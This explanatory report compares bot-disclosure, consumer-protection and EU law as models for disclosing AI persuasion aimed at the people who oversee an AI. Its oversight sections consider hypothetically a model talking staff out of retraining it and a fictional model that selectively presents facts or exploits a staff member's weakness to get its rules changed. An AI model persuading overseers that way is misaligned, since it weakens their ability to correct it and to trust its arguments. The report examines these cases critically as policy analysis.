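# Bot-disclosure and anti-manipulation law as a model for disclosing AI persuasion

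## What do these laws require, and why apply them to an AI that argues with its overseers?

Bot-disclosure laws require people who run automated accounts or AI systems to tell others that they are dealing with a machine. Anti-manipulation laws forbid certain ways of influencing people, chiefly those that depend on going unnoticed. Legislators wrote both to protect members of the public, such as shoppers, voters and customers chatting with a company's help desk. A less familiar question is whether the same rules could govern what an AI system discloses when it argues with the people who supervise it and can correct, retrain or switch it off.

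Three bodies of law supply the models, and consumer protection is the oldest. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2018, law professor Frank Pasquale cited the US Federal Trade Commission's long line of guidance against misleading advertisements and false or missing sponsorship disclosures. He also cited a British broadcasting code that bars subliminal techniques from commercials.

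California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot online to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to prompt a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable.

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques and imposes transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies must design the AI systems they provide so that people learn whenever they are interacting directly with one.

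Lawmakers use both disclosure duties and prohibitions. A disclosure duty leaves the influence lawful but requires someone to supply information with it, so the recipient can judge it. A prohibition bans the influence, and an authority has to decide which messages are covered. (California's statute combines the two in a prohibition that a person can avoid by disclosing.) A pointless notice wastes a little attention and may reassure people who ought to stay wary. An overbroad prohibition deprives people of what they would have learned from the speech it removes, and that loss will matter a good deal when the speaker is an AI system with something true to tell its supervisors.

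### Early calls for machines to identify themselves

The idea is older than California's statute. In September 2010 a British group of roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists drafted five rules for robotics, which went online in 2011 and were formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). Under the fourth rule, designers should not build robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The group had in mind toys that a child grows attached to, and whose manufacturer then claims they have needs that cost the family money. The group wanted people who own or meet a robot to be able to check its true nature and perhaps also what its makers built it to do, which goes beyond disclosing identity. Under the fifth rule, people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, since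 in the group's view the robot itself never is. The laws above also bind people and companies. The duty holder is the person or company that the law requires to disclose and can punish for failing to.

*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposes a law with two parts. Designers should build an autonomous system so that nobody is likely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent, including another AI. The name refers to Alan Turing, in whose test a machine tries to pass for human, and to the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh conceded that the 1865 Act restricted motor vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. But he kept its underlying principle that the public has a right to a warning while it adjusts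 to a new technology, and he accepted that society might repeal his law once AI systems became ordinary.

Walsh also granted that such a law has drawbacks, such as that a robot that passes for human might make a better companion for an elderly person. Some critics thought 2015 was too early for the law, but Walsh replied that people were already confusing humans and machines. A friend had once asked him how a self-service checkout recognised different fruit, and Walsh guessed that it used a classification algorithm. The friend then pointed to a screen behind him that showed a human operator doing the work.

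By 2017 the complaint had moved on to markets and politics. In a New York Times column that July, the law professor Tim Wu called robots posing as people a menace. DemTech, the Oxford project whose research Wu drew on, records his examples in *Please Prove You’re Not a Robot* (2017). They include bots that bought up theatre tickets for resale and bots that used stolen identities to flood a US regulator with comments against net neutrality. In *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed rules to a congressional subcommittee that could be enacted. He asked that any AI system have an "impregnable" off switch, that the humans behind it bear full legal responsibility, and that a computer system be required to disclose that it is an AI. He treated the off switch and the disclosure as separate matters, but both are relevant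 when a system is talking to the people who can switch it off.

Ryan Calo, another law professor, objected in BuzzFeed News in 2018 that bot-disclosure law threatens anonymous speech, because a person accused of being a bot might have to reveal their identity to rebut the charge. This objection has little force inside an AI company, where the model has no anonymity to lose. Supporters of the California bill were worried about Russian interference in the 2016 election, in which many bots spread false information from fake accounts, but Calo doubted that disclosure would address the deepest harms. His doubt largely applies to AI persuasion too, because accurately labeling the speaker can leave the harmful part of the message unchanged.

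### Overseers and AI persuasion

Most of these proposals assume a person who might not know they are dealing with a machine, but an overseer does know. Here, an overseer is a person with authority to correct, retrain, restrict or stop an AI system, or to change the rules it follows. Some work for the developer, some supervise the system at a company that uses it, and some are outside auditors.

AI persuasion is an AI system's attempt to change what a person believes, values or decides, by any means from a careful argument with good evidence to a lie. The word "attempt" is awkward because it suggests an intention. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether concepts like persuasion and manipulation, once reserved for persons, apply to a system's output when no human intended the influence. For most purposes, that question can stay open. If a system's instructions, its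 written reasoning or the steady pattern of its outputs points towards one decision, there is an aim that somebody could disclose.

Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves, often covertly. Each law words the distinction differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a reasonable first version of it, in which persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get around deliberate scrutiny.

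Persuasion matters more in oversight than in most settings because the overseer's judgement is the safety measure. Suppose staff plan to retrain a model because they suspect a flaw in its values, and the model convinces them there is no flaw. This avoids a mistake if the model is right. But if it is wrong, the flaw remains, and the people best placed to catch it now believe it doesn't exist. The flaw may even have shaped the argument that convinced them.

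*Human Control* (2023) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues of a "corrigible" system, roughly one that accepts correction. Such a system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, preserves their ability to do so, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. The last requirement belongs with the others because an off switch gives little protection if the system has persuaded everyone not to use it.

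Developers have since written similar requirements into their own documents. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, asks them to influence the people who oversee them only "through legitimate means". Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being aware of it, and humans cannot yet verify which models deserve trust. A model with such flaws could argue fluently and sincerely for the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* has a related norm that models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, but that norm covers users, most of whom have no authority over how OpenAI trains the model.

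Forbidding an AI system to argue with its overseers would make their mistakes harder to correct, since the system may be the first to spot them. Anthropic hopes that where Claude sees "further and more truly" than its makers, it can help them see better. The company accepts strong disagreement through legitimate channels and has committed to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect Claude. A system forbidden to argue could not offer that help, disagreement or feedback, and it might have to keep quiet about a rule that was causing harm.

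*Human Control* describes a technical version of the same problem. One way to stop a system from interfering with shutdown is to remove its incentive to do so, for example with a finely tuned reward that compensates it for the shutdown. But an agent with no incentive to influence an instruction may also have no incentive to inform the human properly before the human gives it. Overseers need that candour, and it seems harder to engineer than silence or neutrality.

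### Four things to disclose

If argument stays lawful, the remaining question is what should be disclosed with it. "Disclosure" covers at least four pieces of information. The sample notices below come from an imaginary chatbot that campaigns for a new road.

| Kind of disclosure | What the person learns | Sample notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity disclosure | The other party is an AI system | "You are chatting with an AI." |
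| Disclosure of the principal | On whose behalf the AI system or speaker is acting | "The Bypass Campaign runs this chatbot." |
| Intent disclosure | The communication aims to change their view or decision, and in which direction | "Its goal is to win your support for the bypass." |
| Disclosure of means | How the speaker selected, ordered or tailored the message to influence them | "It leads with the arguments that have worked best on commuters." |

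A speaker can disclose any one of these without disclosing the rest. A chatbot with a prominent AI label may still conceal who pays for it. A reader can identify the principal and the intent from a lobbyist's letter, but can't tell why the lobbyist chose six particular facts out of sixty.

Some laws already require disclosure of more than identity. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, point to EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which does not cover AI chatbots. Under the regulation, a political advertisement must be labelled as such and name its sponsor. If personal data was used to target it, the recipient must also be told the main targeting parameters and the logic behind them. The sponsor's name discloses the principal, and the targeting parameters disclose part of the means. The label comes close to disclosing intent, since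 it warns readers that someone wants to influence them, though it need not specify in which direction.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use "intent disclosure" to mean disclosing the position a chatbot will argue for, its method of persuasion, and its instruction to conceal the goal. This covers both intent and means, which the table separates. The narrower terms are more useful for oversight, because an overseer could easily know one without the other.

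### A case in three versions

In a fictional case, an AI developer asks a model it uses internally to help revise the written rules that the model's successors will follow. Three staff members decide what goes into those rules. The model argues to them that one rule is morally wrong and that they should change it. All three know they are dealing with an AI.

- **Version A.** The model states its aim. It tells the staff that it wants the rule changed and that it is arguing for that result.
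- **Version B.** Everything the model tells them is true. It hides the fact that it chose those truths, and put them in that order, to get the rule changed.
- **Version C.** The model does what it does in version B, and it also makes false statements or plays on a weakness that it knows one of the three to have, such as a dread of seeming callous.

Version B is the trickiest because the model openly tells the staff that the rule is wrong, but they can't see how it chose its material. They may therefore mistake material selected for effect for a fair survey of the question. The rule's merits are the same in all three versions, and the model may even be right about it.

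The setting is plausible because Anthropic acknowledges that several Claude models contributed to the constitution that guides Claude's training, and it promises to work with Claude to find things that would update the document's norms. Nothing in the constitution suggests that any model behaved as in version B or C. Anthropic's own standard, which is not a law, would count against both versions. Under that standard, creating a false impression is deception even if the speaker does it with technically true statements or selective emphasis. As a rule of thumb for manipulation, a model should take it as a red flag if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable sharing with them.

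## What does California's bot-disclosure law cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which the governor signed on 28 September 2018 and which took effect on 1 July 2019, prohibits one particular kind of deception. A company can run an unlabelled chatbot in California without violating it. The statute is much narrower than the general duty described in press coverage such as *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*, a news article reposted by Stanford CIS.

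### The elements of a violation

A plaintiff or prosecutor would have to prove all of the following:

- A person used a bot. "Person" includes companies, associations and government agencies as well as individuals. A bot is an automated online account on which people produce none, or almost none, of the posts and other actions.
- The person used the bot to communicate online with somebody in California. "Online" means on a public-facing website or application, which leaves out a company's internal tools.
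- The person intended to mislead the other party about the bot's artificial identity.
- The person did this "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving" the other party about the content of the message.
- The aim was to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The two requirements about deceit limit the law's scope the most. Suppose a furniture shop calls its chatbot Dan and gives it a photograph of a salesman, hoping customers will take it for a human. Dan quotes the correct price and dimensions of a mattress. The shop wants a sale and wants to mislead customers about what Dan is, but it has told them nothing false about the mattress. Whether it has broken the law depends on whether posing as a human is enough to count as deceiving someone about the content of the message. If it is, the requirement about content adds almost nothing.

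The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* praises the statute but acknowledges that its wording leaves unclear whether there is one intent requirement or two. Two seems the more natural reading, since courts usually avoid interpretations that make a phrase redundant. On that reading, Dan is lawful under this statute, though perhaps not under ordinary consumer law.

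Both requirements also concern the state of mind of the person using the bot. That made sense for scripted bots, whose operators generally knew what the script contained. A generative model can produce text saying it is human without being instructed to, so its operator may not have intended to mislead anyone.

The definition of a bot is also open to dispute. The Knight essay reads it as excluding people who schedule posts or set up automatic replies, because a person is still behind most of what such an account does. It's less clear whether the definition covers an account where a model writes every post and a person approves each one before it goes out. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether those posts are the result of a person.

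The disclosure that protects a bot's user from liability must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. This safe harbour requires identity disclosure and nothing else. Once the shop has properly labelled Dan as a bot, it isn't liable under this section even if Dan then lies about the mattress. (Other laws against lying about mattresses still apply.)

California's older rule for automated phone calls requires more disclosure than its bot statute. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) summarises it, a live human voice must first explain the nature of the call and give the name, address and telephone number of the business behind it. The caller must then ask whether the person is willing to hear the recording, and say if it uses an artificial voice. The person is therefore told who is behind the call and given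 at least a hint of its purpose, neither of which the bot statute requires.

The statute imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms, including web hosts and internet providers. An early draft would have required platforms to take reports of suspected bots and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove the account. The Knight essay warns that, under that draft, platforms would have complied with malicious reports because removing an account takes less work than investigating it. The essay also says the enacted law applies only to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but this is a misreading. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the enacted text uses only in the exemption. The prohibition covers bots on public-facing sites of any size.

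### Who could enforce it

SB 1001 contains no penalty, names no enforcement agency and gives a deceived person no right to sue under it directly. The most likely route to court is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and so allows a plaintiff to base a claim on a violation of another statute. National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* describes this route for a 2026 chatbot law that also gives individuals no right to sue directly, and the same reasoning should apply to SB 1001.

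Enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law would work better for shoppers than for voters. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and someone whom a bot tricked into voting for a candidate usually hasn't. Public prosecutors don't have to show such a loss, but they would still need to show a business practice. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that undisclosed bots may also lead to claims under states' general laws on unfair and deceptive practices, even where no specific disclosure statute exists.

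No lawsuit under section 17941 is publicly known. That is weak evidence of how often people break the law, because people who never discover they were talking to a bot won't know to complain, and prosecutors can settle a matter privately with a warning letter.

### Persuasion that seeks neither a sale nor a vote

An experiment on Reddit shows how much the last element excludes. On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Over about four months ending in early 2025, University of Zurich researchers used accounts there to post more than 1,700 comments written by AI models, without telling the people they were arguing with that AI was involved. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

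Some of the comments used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one arm of the experiment, a model guessed a user's age, gender, politics and other traits from their posting history to tailor the reply. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their mind, and the researchers' draft paper claimed that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. That figure calls for caution because the draft was not peer reviewed, and the researchers decided not to publish it after the outcry. The figure also combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of made-up personal testimony.

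Most of the elements of SB 1001 fit these facts well. Reddit is public-facing and has many users in California. The researchers concealed that the commenters were artificial, and a false account of surviving rape deceives the reader about content under any interpretation. But the researchers weren't selling anything, and they wanted to see whether people would change their views, not to influence their vote in an election. There is no violation without a sales or election purpose. The researchers also reported that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it, so they could have argued that the accounts weren't bots.

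The episode involved a hidden identity, false statements and covert tailoring, but the purpose of the persuasion puts it outside the statute. A bot that used the same methods to sell mattresses could be unlawful.

### The attempt at a general duty

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a bill that would have closed much of this gap. AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, shows that it kept the old prohibition and added three duties for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. The user of the bot would have to ensure that it

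- discloses that it is a bot when it first communicates with a person,
- truthfully answers any later question about whether it is a bot or a human, and
- doesn't try to mislead anyone about this.

The new duties did not depend on an intent to deceive, a sale or a vote. The bill originally required disclosure before any interaction, but an amendment moved it to the bot's first communication. Public prosecutors could have sought an injunction or a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation, and the bill would have removed the exemption for platforms. The National AI Youth Council, which sponsored the bill, objected that the 2018 law's "outdated intent-based standard" did not address the wider dangers of deception by AI.

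An example in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) shows why the bill included both an opening label and a duty to answer truthfully. Meta labelled its celebrity-styled chatbots as AI at the start of a conversation. When reporters from WIRED asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" and kept denying it under repeated questioning. A user who had overlooked or forgotten the label would have had only that false answer to rely on.

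Amendments also narrowed the bill to generative AI that a reasonable person could believe to be human, which would have excluded an obvious cartoon character in a video game. They further limited it to autonomous communication, to exempt bots under some form of human oversight. That second limit might again have exempted the Reddit experiment, because the researchers claimed to have reviewed each comment. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose, since checking posts for harmful content doesn't tell readers that a machine wrote them.

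The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August, and LegiScan lists no action since. Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) reports that the legislature finished its 2026 session on 31 August 2026. There is no sign that AB 410 was revived, and the official summary of another chatbot bill, which the governor signed four weeks later, still describes the 2018 prohibition as existing law.

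### Narrower laws with wider triggers

States have instead passed laws for particular kinds of chatbot. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). In September 2026 California replaced the law's provisions on minors. The new duties include periodically reminding child users during long sessions that they are interacting with an AI, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

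Another California law, AB 1609, covers customer service at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, whatever their motive. They must also offer a way to reach a real person and make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or book an appointment. Only public prosecutors can sue under the law directly, for up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one.

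Utah, Maine and New York have their own rules, and the events that trigger a notice differ a good deal:

| Law | In force | What triggers the notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | January 2026 | A reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human |
| California AB 1609 (customer service at large businesses) | From January 2027 | A reasonable person is likely to mistake the chatbot for a human |
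| Utah (consumer transactions) | May 2024, amended May 2025 | The consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI |
| Maine (trade with consumers) | September 2025 | The chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human |
| New York (AI companions) | November 2025 | An interaction begins (at most one notice a day), and again every three hours while it continues |

Utah adds a stricter rule for licensed occupations, whose members must disclose the AI without waiting for a question when the interaction is high-risk.

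None of these triggers depends on the operator's intent. A prosecutor in Maine can consider how a reasonable consumer would perceive the chatbot, which is much easier than proving what a company's managers intended. But each law applies in a narrower setting. None of the five would cover the Zurich accounts, because they were neither companions nor dealing with customers.

A disclosure requirement triggered by likely confusion also stops applying when the user plainly knows that the other party is an AI. New York instead requires the operator to repeat the notice every three hours, even to a user who has never been in doubt. The legislature was evidently worried about people who know they are talking to an AI but stop giving that fact weight. But the notice still discloses only that fact, so an operator could satisfy the disclosure rule even if its companion spent the three hours persuading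 the user to buy a subscription.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment gives American legislators a reason to write narrow bot laws. It limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it, and a mandatory label makes the person behind a bot state something they might prefer to leave out. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) considered a law that would require every bot to identify itself. They accepted that such a law is far from censorship, but held that the First Amendment covers bot speech, partly because people make the bots and partly because listeners have a right to receive what bots produce.

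How good a reason the government needs depends on the setting, and it has the most freedom in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe costs. A state may require factual commercial disclosures like this if they are reasonably related to preventing deception. Restrictions on commercial speech face the stricter test of *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. Courts have also upheld disclosure requirements in elections, including notices identifying who is behind campaign advertisements.

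Even in commerce, there are limits on what the government can make companies say. Lamo and Calo describe a disagreement between two federal appeals courts over graphic warnings on cigarette packets. One court accepted the warnings as information, while the other saw them as an attempt to make tobacco companies deliver the government's opinion that people should stop smoking. "You are chatting with an AI" is safely factual. A compulsory notice that a chatbot is trying to influence the reader would be easier to challenge, at least where the operator disputes any such aim.

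Lamo and Calo doubted that any single justification could support a label on every bot outside commerce and elections. Their example was @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posted storylines and may or may not have been automated. If an artist wants the audience to wonder whether an account is a bot, a label spoils the work, and there may be no other way to get the same effect. Lamo and Calo also gave a reason for Calo's earlier doubt that labels would prevent the worst harms. Thousands of labeled bots can still make a politician look popular or push a topic into the trending list, because few people inspect the accounts one at a time.

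California's law, SB 1001, regulates only bots that cause a specific harm, an approach Lamo and Calo also recommend. This makes the law harder to defend in court. Courts are fairly lenient towards rules on the time, place or manner of speech, such as a limit on the volume of a concert, but only if the rule doesn't depend on subject matter. SB 1001 does, because it singles out sales and elections. The Knight essay defends it as narrowly tailored under the lenient test, but Lamo and Calo are more persuasive here because they show that the test can't apply to such a law. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests reducing the legal risk by widening the commercial part of the statute, so that legislators no longer appear to be targeting political speech.

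SB 1001's two requirements about deceit make it weak as a disclosure rule, but they are probably also its best defence in court. An operator who doesn't intend to deceive anyone doesn't have to disclose anything, so the law compels very little speech.

Enforcing the law could expose anonymous speakers. Calo and Lamo give the example of an eccentric Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it as an undisclosed election bot. The prosecutor can hardly investigate without finding out who runs the account, and if the critic turns out to be human, the investigation has exposed a lawful anonymous speaker to the politician. A platform or a trusted third party could certify that a person is behind the account, but the prosecutor would not have to accept the certificate. A mandatory label would also let platforms or foreign governments block all labelled bot speech.

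These arguments came up again in 2025, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a disclosure rule for all bots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The committee called both claims debatable. It replied in part that a generative model's output is only loosely connected to any human's expression, because no programmer decides what the model will produce. This reply drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. The committee conceded that some people shape a model's output so carefully that it carries their own message.

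That reply is weaker than it looks, because AB 410 put the duty on the person using the bot, and that person has free-speech rights no matter how loosely the bot's other sentences are connected to them. The committee made a stronger argument when it noted that the bill did not limit what a bot could talk about, and that courts review disclosure requirements more leniently than other restrictions and routinely uphold them.

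The committee disagreed with Lamo and Calo about whether people's interest in knowing that they are talking to a machine is strong enough to justify required disclosure when no sale, election or specific harm is involved. The committee thought it was in virtually any setting where someone might reasonably mistake a bot for a person. Lamo and Calo found it hard to imagine a justification that would hold across settings, but they wrote when, by their own account, it wasn't hard to tell a person from a bot. Better bots have strengthened the committee's case, since more people can now make the mistake. They have also made the anonymity problem worse, because holding a conversation no longer does much to clear a person wrongly accused of being a bot, as it could in 2019.

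Oakland Privacy, a local group that opposed the bill in the Assembly, defended the 2018 law's narrow scope. One of its members had built a bot that posted an alert whenever a Bay Area council put surveillance technology on its agenda. That bot was openly a bot, but the group expected whistleblowers to use bots too, and wanted the law to stay focused on malicious and deceptive ones. The group was open to adding other kinds of deception to the statute's list. Such an amendment could have covered the account that posed as a rape survivor on Reddit without requiring a label on every harmless bot.

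## How does consumer law treat persuasion that hides its purpose?

Consumer law has long required sellers to disclose that they are selling, which is closer than the bot statutes to a duty to say "I am trying to persuade you". The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) describes a 1976 case in which encyclopedia salespeople got into people's homes by posing as researchers or by delivering gifts. The FTC ordered the seller's representatives to present a card disclosing the purpose of the visit before they went in. Householders could already see that the visitor was a person, but without the card they didn't know why the visitor had come.

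### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that it finds deception when three conditions hold.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that the seller made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that is likely to mislead. It doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. An omission counts if buyers needed the missing information to avoid being misled by what the seller did say or do, but sellers don't have to volunteer everything a buyer would find useful.

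The FTC then considers how a consumer acting reasonably would take the message. Sellers aren't responsible for every odd misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a message can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges the message by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, while doctors bring professional knowledge to drug advertisements. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's safety staff would count as a sophisticated audience, so it would be harder to show that a message was likely to mislead them.

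Lastly, the deception must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product or service. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims and for claims about matters such as health, safety and cost. It doesn't require separate proof of injury, because a consumer who would otherwise have chosen differently has been harmed.

None of these conditions depends on the seller's intent. Intent only makes deception easier for the FTC to prove, because the agency presumes that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. A company whose chatbot claims to be human without being instructed to may therefore avoid liability under California's SB 1001 and still be liable for deception under Section 5.

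### Advertisements that look like something else

The FTC's 2015 policy deals with "native" advertising, which copies the look of the news stories, videos or posts around it. An advertisement is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source in a way likely to affect their behaviour, even if all its claims about the product are true. People tend to trust a message more when they think it is independent, and they may read something they would have skipped if they had recognised it as an advertisement.

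The FTC had applied this principle for decades. One bookseller mailed advertisements made to look like a book review torn from a magazine, with a ripped left edge, part of an unrelated article on the back and a sticky note reading "Try this. It works! J." A television advertisement for sunglasses was made to look like an investigative consumer programme examining whether the product was a rip-off. In both cases the FTC objected to the format without challenging the claims about the product.

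The usual remedy is a label, but its wording and position matter. In the late 1960s, the FTC considered a newspaper column of paid restaurant write-ups and suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to the text. It also warned that some advertisements copy a news article so exactly that the label would be useless. In 2003, a federal court held in a stock promotion case that the word "Advertorial" did not tell investors that the companies featured in the articles had paid for them. The FTC later alleged that fake news sites selling products such as weight-loss pills were deceptive, even though some of the sites carried the same word in small print at the top.

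A label can also come too late. If an ad's headline in a news feed looks like journalism, a notice on the page behind it doesn't cure the deception, because the reader has already clicked. The FTC calls this a misleading door opener, and it may be illegal even if the customer learns the truth before buying anything. Congress applied the idea to telephone sales in 1994, when it required telemarketers to disclose "promptly and clearly" that the purpose of a call is to sell something. This is nearly pure intent disclosure, because the person learns what the caller wants before hearing the pitch.

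An advertisement needs no label if nobody would mistake it for anything else. The FTC's example is a picture of a sports car with an invitation to come and drive it.

The FTC's policy on native advertising requires much less disclosure of how an advertisement persuades than of its commercial purpose. The FTC recognised that advertisers can tailor these advertisements to a person's known preferences, and said it would judge tailored ones by their effect on the people targeted. But it left the data collection behind the tailoring to its separate guidance on privacy. Readers can therefore see from a correct label that they are being sold something, but not why they received that version of the advertisement.

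Search results are a partial exception, because the required disclosure reveals something about how the company selected and ordered the information. The FTC holds that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, using impartial criteria, so the search engine must clearly disclose when someone has paid for a result to be included or ranked higher.

### Paid opinions

The FTC's Endorsement Guides apply similar reasoning to recommendations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), an advertiser's connection to an endorser must be disclosed clearly if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and the audience wouldn't reasonably expect it. Payments and family or personal relationships can all count. In one case the FTC describes, employees of a public relations firm posed as ordinary players to review a client's games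 in an app store.

The same edition of the Guides also covers a website that reviews headphones. The website's ranking method is misleading if it places some products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the operator, even if the reviews contain no false statements about the headphones.

In 2023 the FTC revised its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, which say that online disclosures must be unavoidable to be effective. *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, notes that bots and AI-generated influencers may now qualify as endorsers, so advertisers can be liable for what they say. JD Supra's *Updated FTC Endorsement Guides* explains that the Guides are advice about how the FTC reads Section 5, not law in themselves, and that an advertiser who ignores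 them risks being sued on that reading.

### JDI Dating

The FTC used these powers against automated profiles years before California had a bot law. JDI Dating, an English company, ran 18 dating websites where anyone could set up a free profile. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014), new members typically received a "wink" from another user within minutes of joining. Over the next few days they got more winks, written messages and requests for photos, apparently from people living nearby. Free members often couldn't read or answer these without a subscription, which cost roughly $10 to $30 a month.

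Many of the admirers who messaged JDI's customers were "Virtual Cupids", fake profiles that the company had created with photographs and personal details. A computer generated their messages and sent them at fixed intervals after a customer joined. The only sign that a profile was fake was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page. JDI explained this logo only in its terms and conditions, which didn't show it, so even a customer who noticed the logo would have had trouble finding out what it meant.

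The FTC alleged that JDI had misrepresented computer-generated messages as coming from real people, and that this had induced many members to pay. It also alleged that JDI had renewed subscriptions automatically without proper notice. The parties settled at once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014) required the company and its chief executive, who neither admitted nor denied the allegations, to pay $616,165. The payment also covered the renewal claims, so it doesn't measure the harm from the fake profiles alone.

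The order let JDI keep the Virtual Cupids if it told people clearly, before they enrolled, that some communications would come from computer-generated profiles, and if it stopped misrepresenting those profiles as the people in the pictures. These conditions required identity disclosure, but JDI didn't have to say that the messages were meant to sell subscriptions, perhaps because a customer who knows that the dating site itself sends the flirtatious messages can work out why. An overseer who knows that a message comes from an AI model can't infer its aim in the same way.

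Similar cases followed. In 2016 the FTC charged the operators of Ashley Madison, a dating site, with passing off messages from fake "engager profiles" as coming from real women. The case also involved poor data security, and the settlement imposed an $8.75 million judgment, partly suspended on payment of $828,500. In 2025 the Justice Department filed a complaint against the company behind Sendit, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. It alleged that the company had generated millions of anonymous messages itself, many provocative or romantic, and then sold memberships by promising to reveal the senders.

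### The European test

The European Union's main law in this area is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, and its central concept is material distortion. A commercial practice materially distorts a consumer's behaviour if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. The EU's legislators later adapted this test for the AI Act. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, it is enough that the practice is likely to influence the average consumer's decision.

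Consumer law judges persuasion by its effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. If a trader targets a particular group, the standard becomes the average member of that group. This works fairly well for a poster or a television advertisement, which everyone sees in the same form. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it may be of little help when an AI system sends highly personalised messages designed to manipulate one individual. An appeal that exploits one person's fear of seeming callous might not sway the average consumer, so an authority applying this standard could find nothing wrong with it.

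Article 7(2) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the closest EU consumer law comes to a general duty to disclose intent. A trader commits a misleading omission by failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice, unless that intent is already apparent from the context. The omission must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

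The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't need to show any effect on consumers. One is disguised advertising, where a trader pays for editorial content that promotes a product and doesn't make this clear. Another is falsely claiming or creating the impression that the trader isn't acting for business purposes, or posing as a consumer. JDI's Virtual Cupids, which appeared to be fellow members looking for a date, would probably have fallen under this ban.

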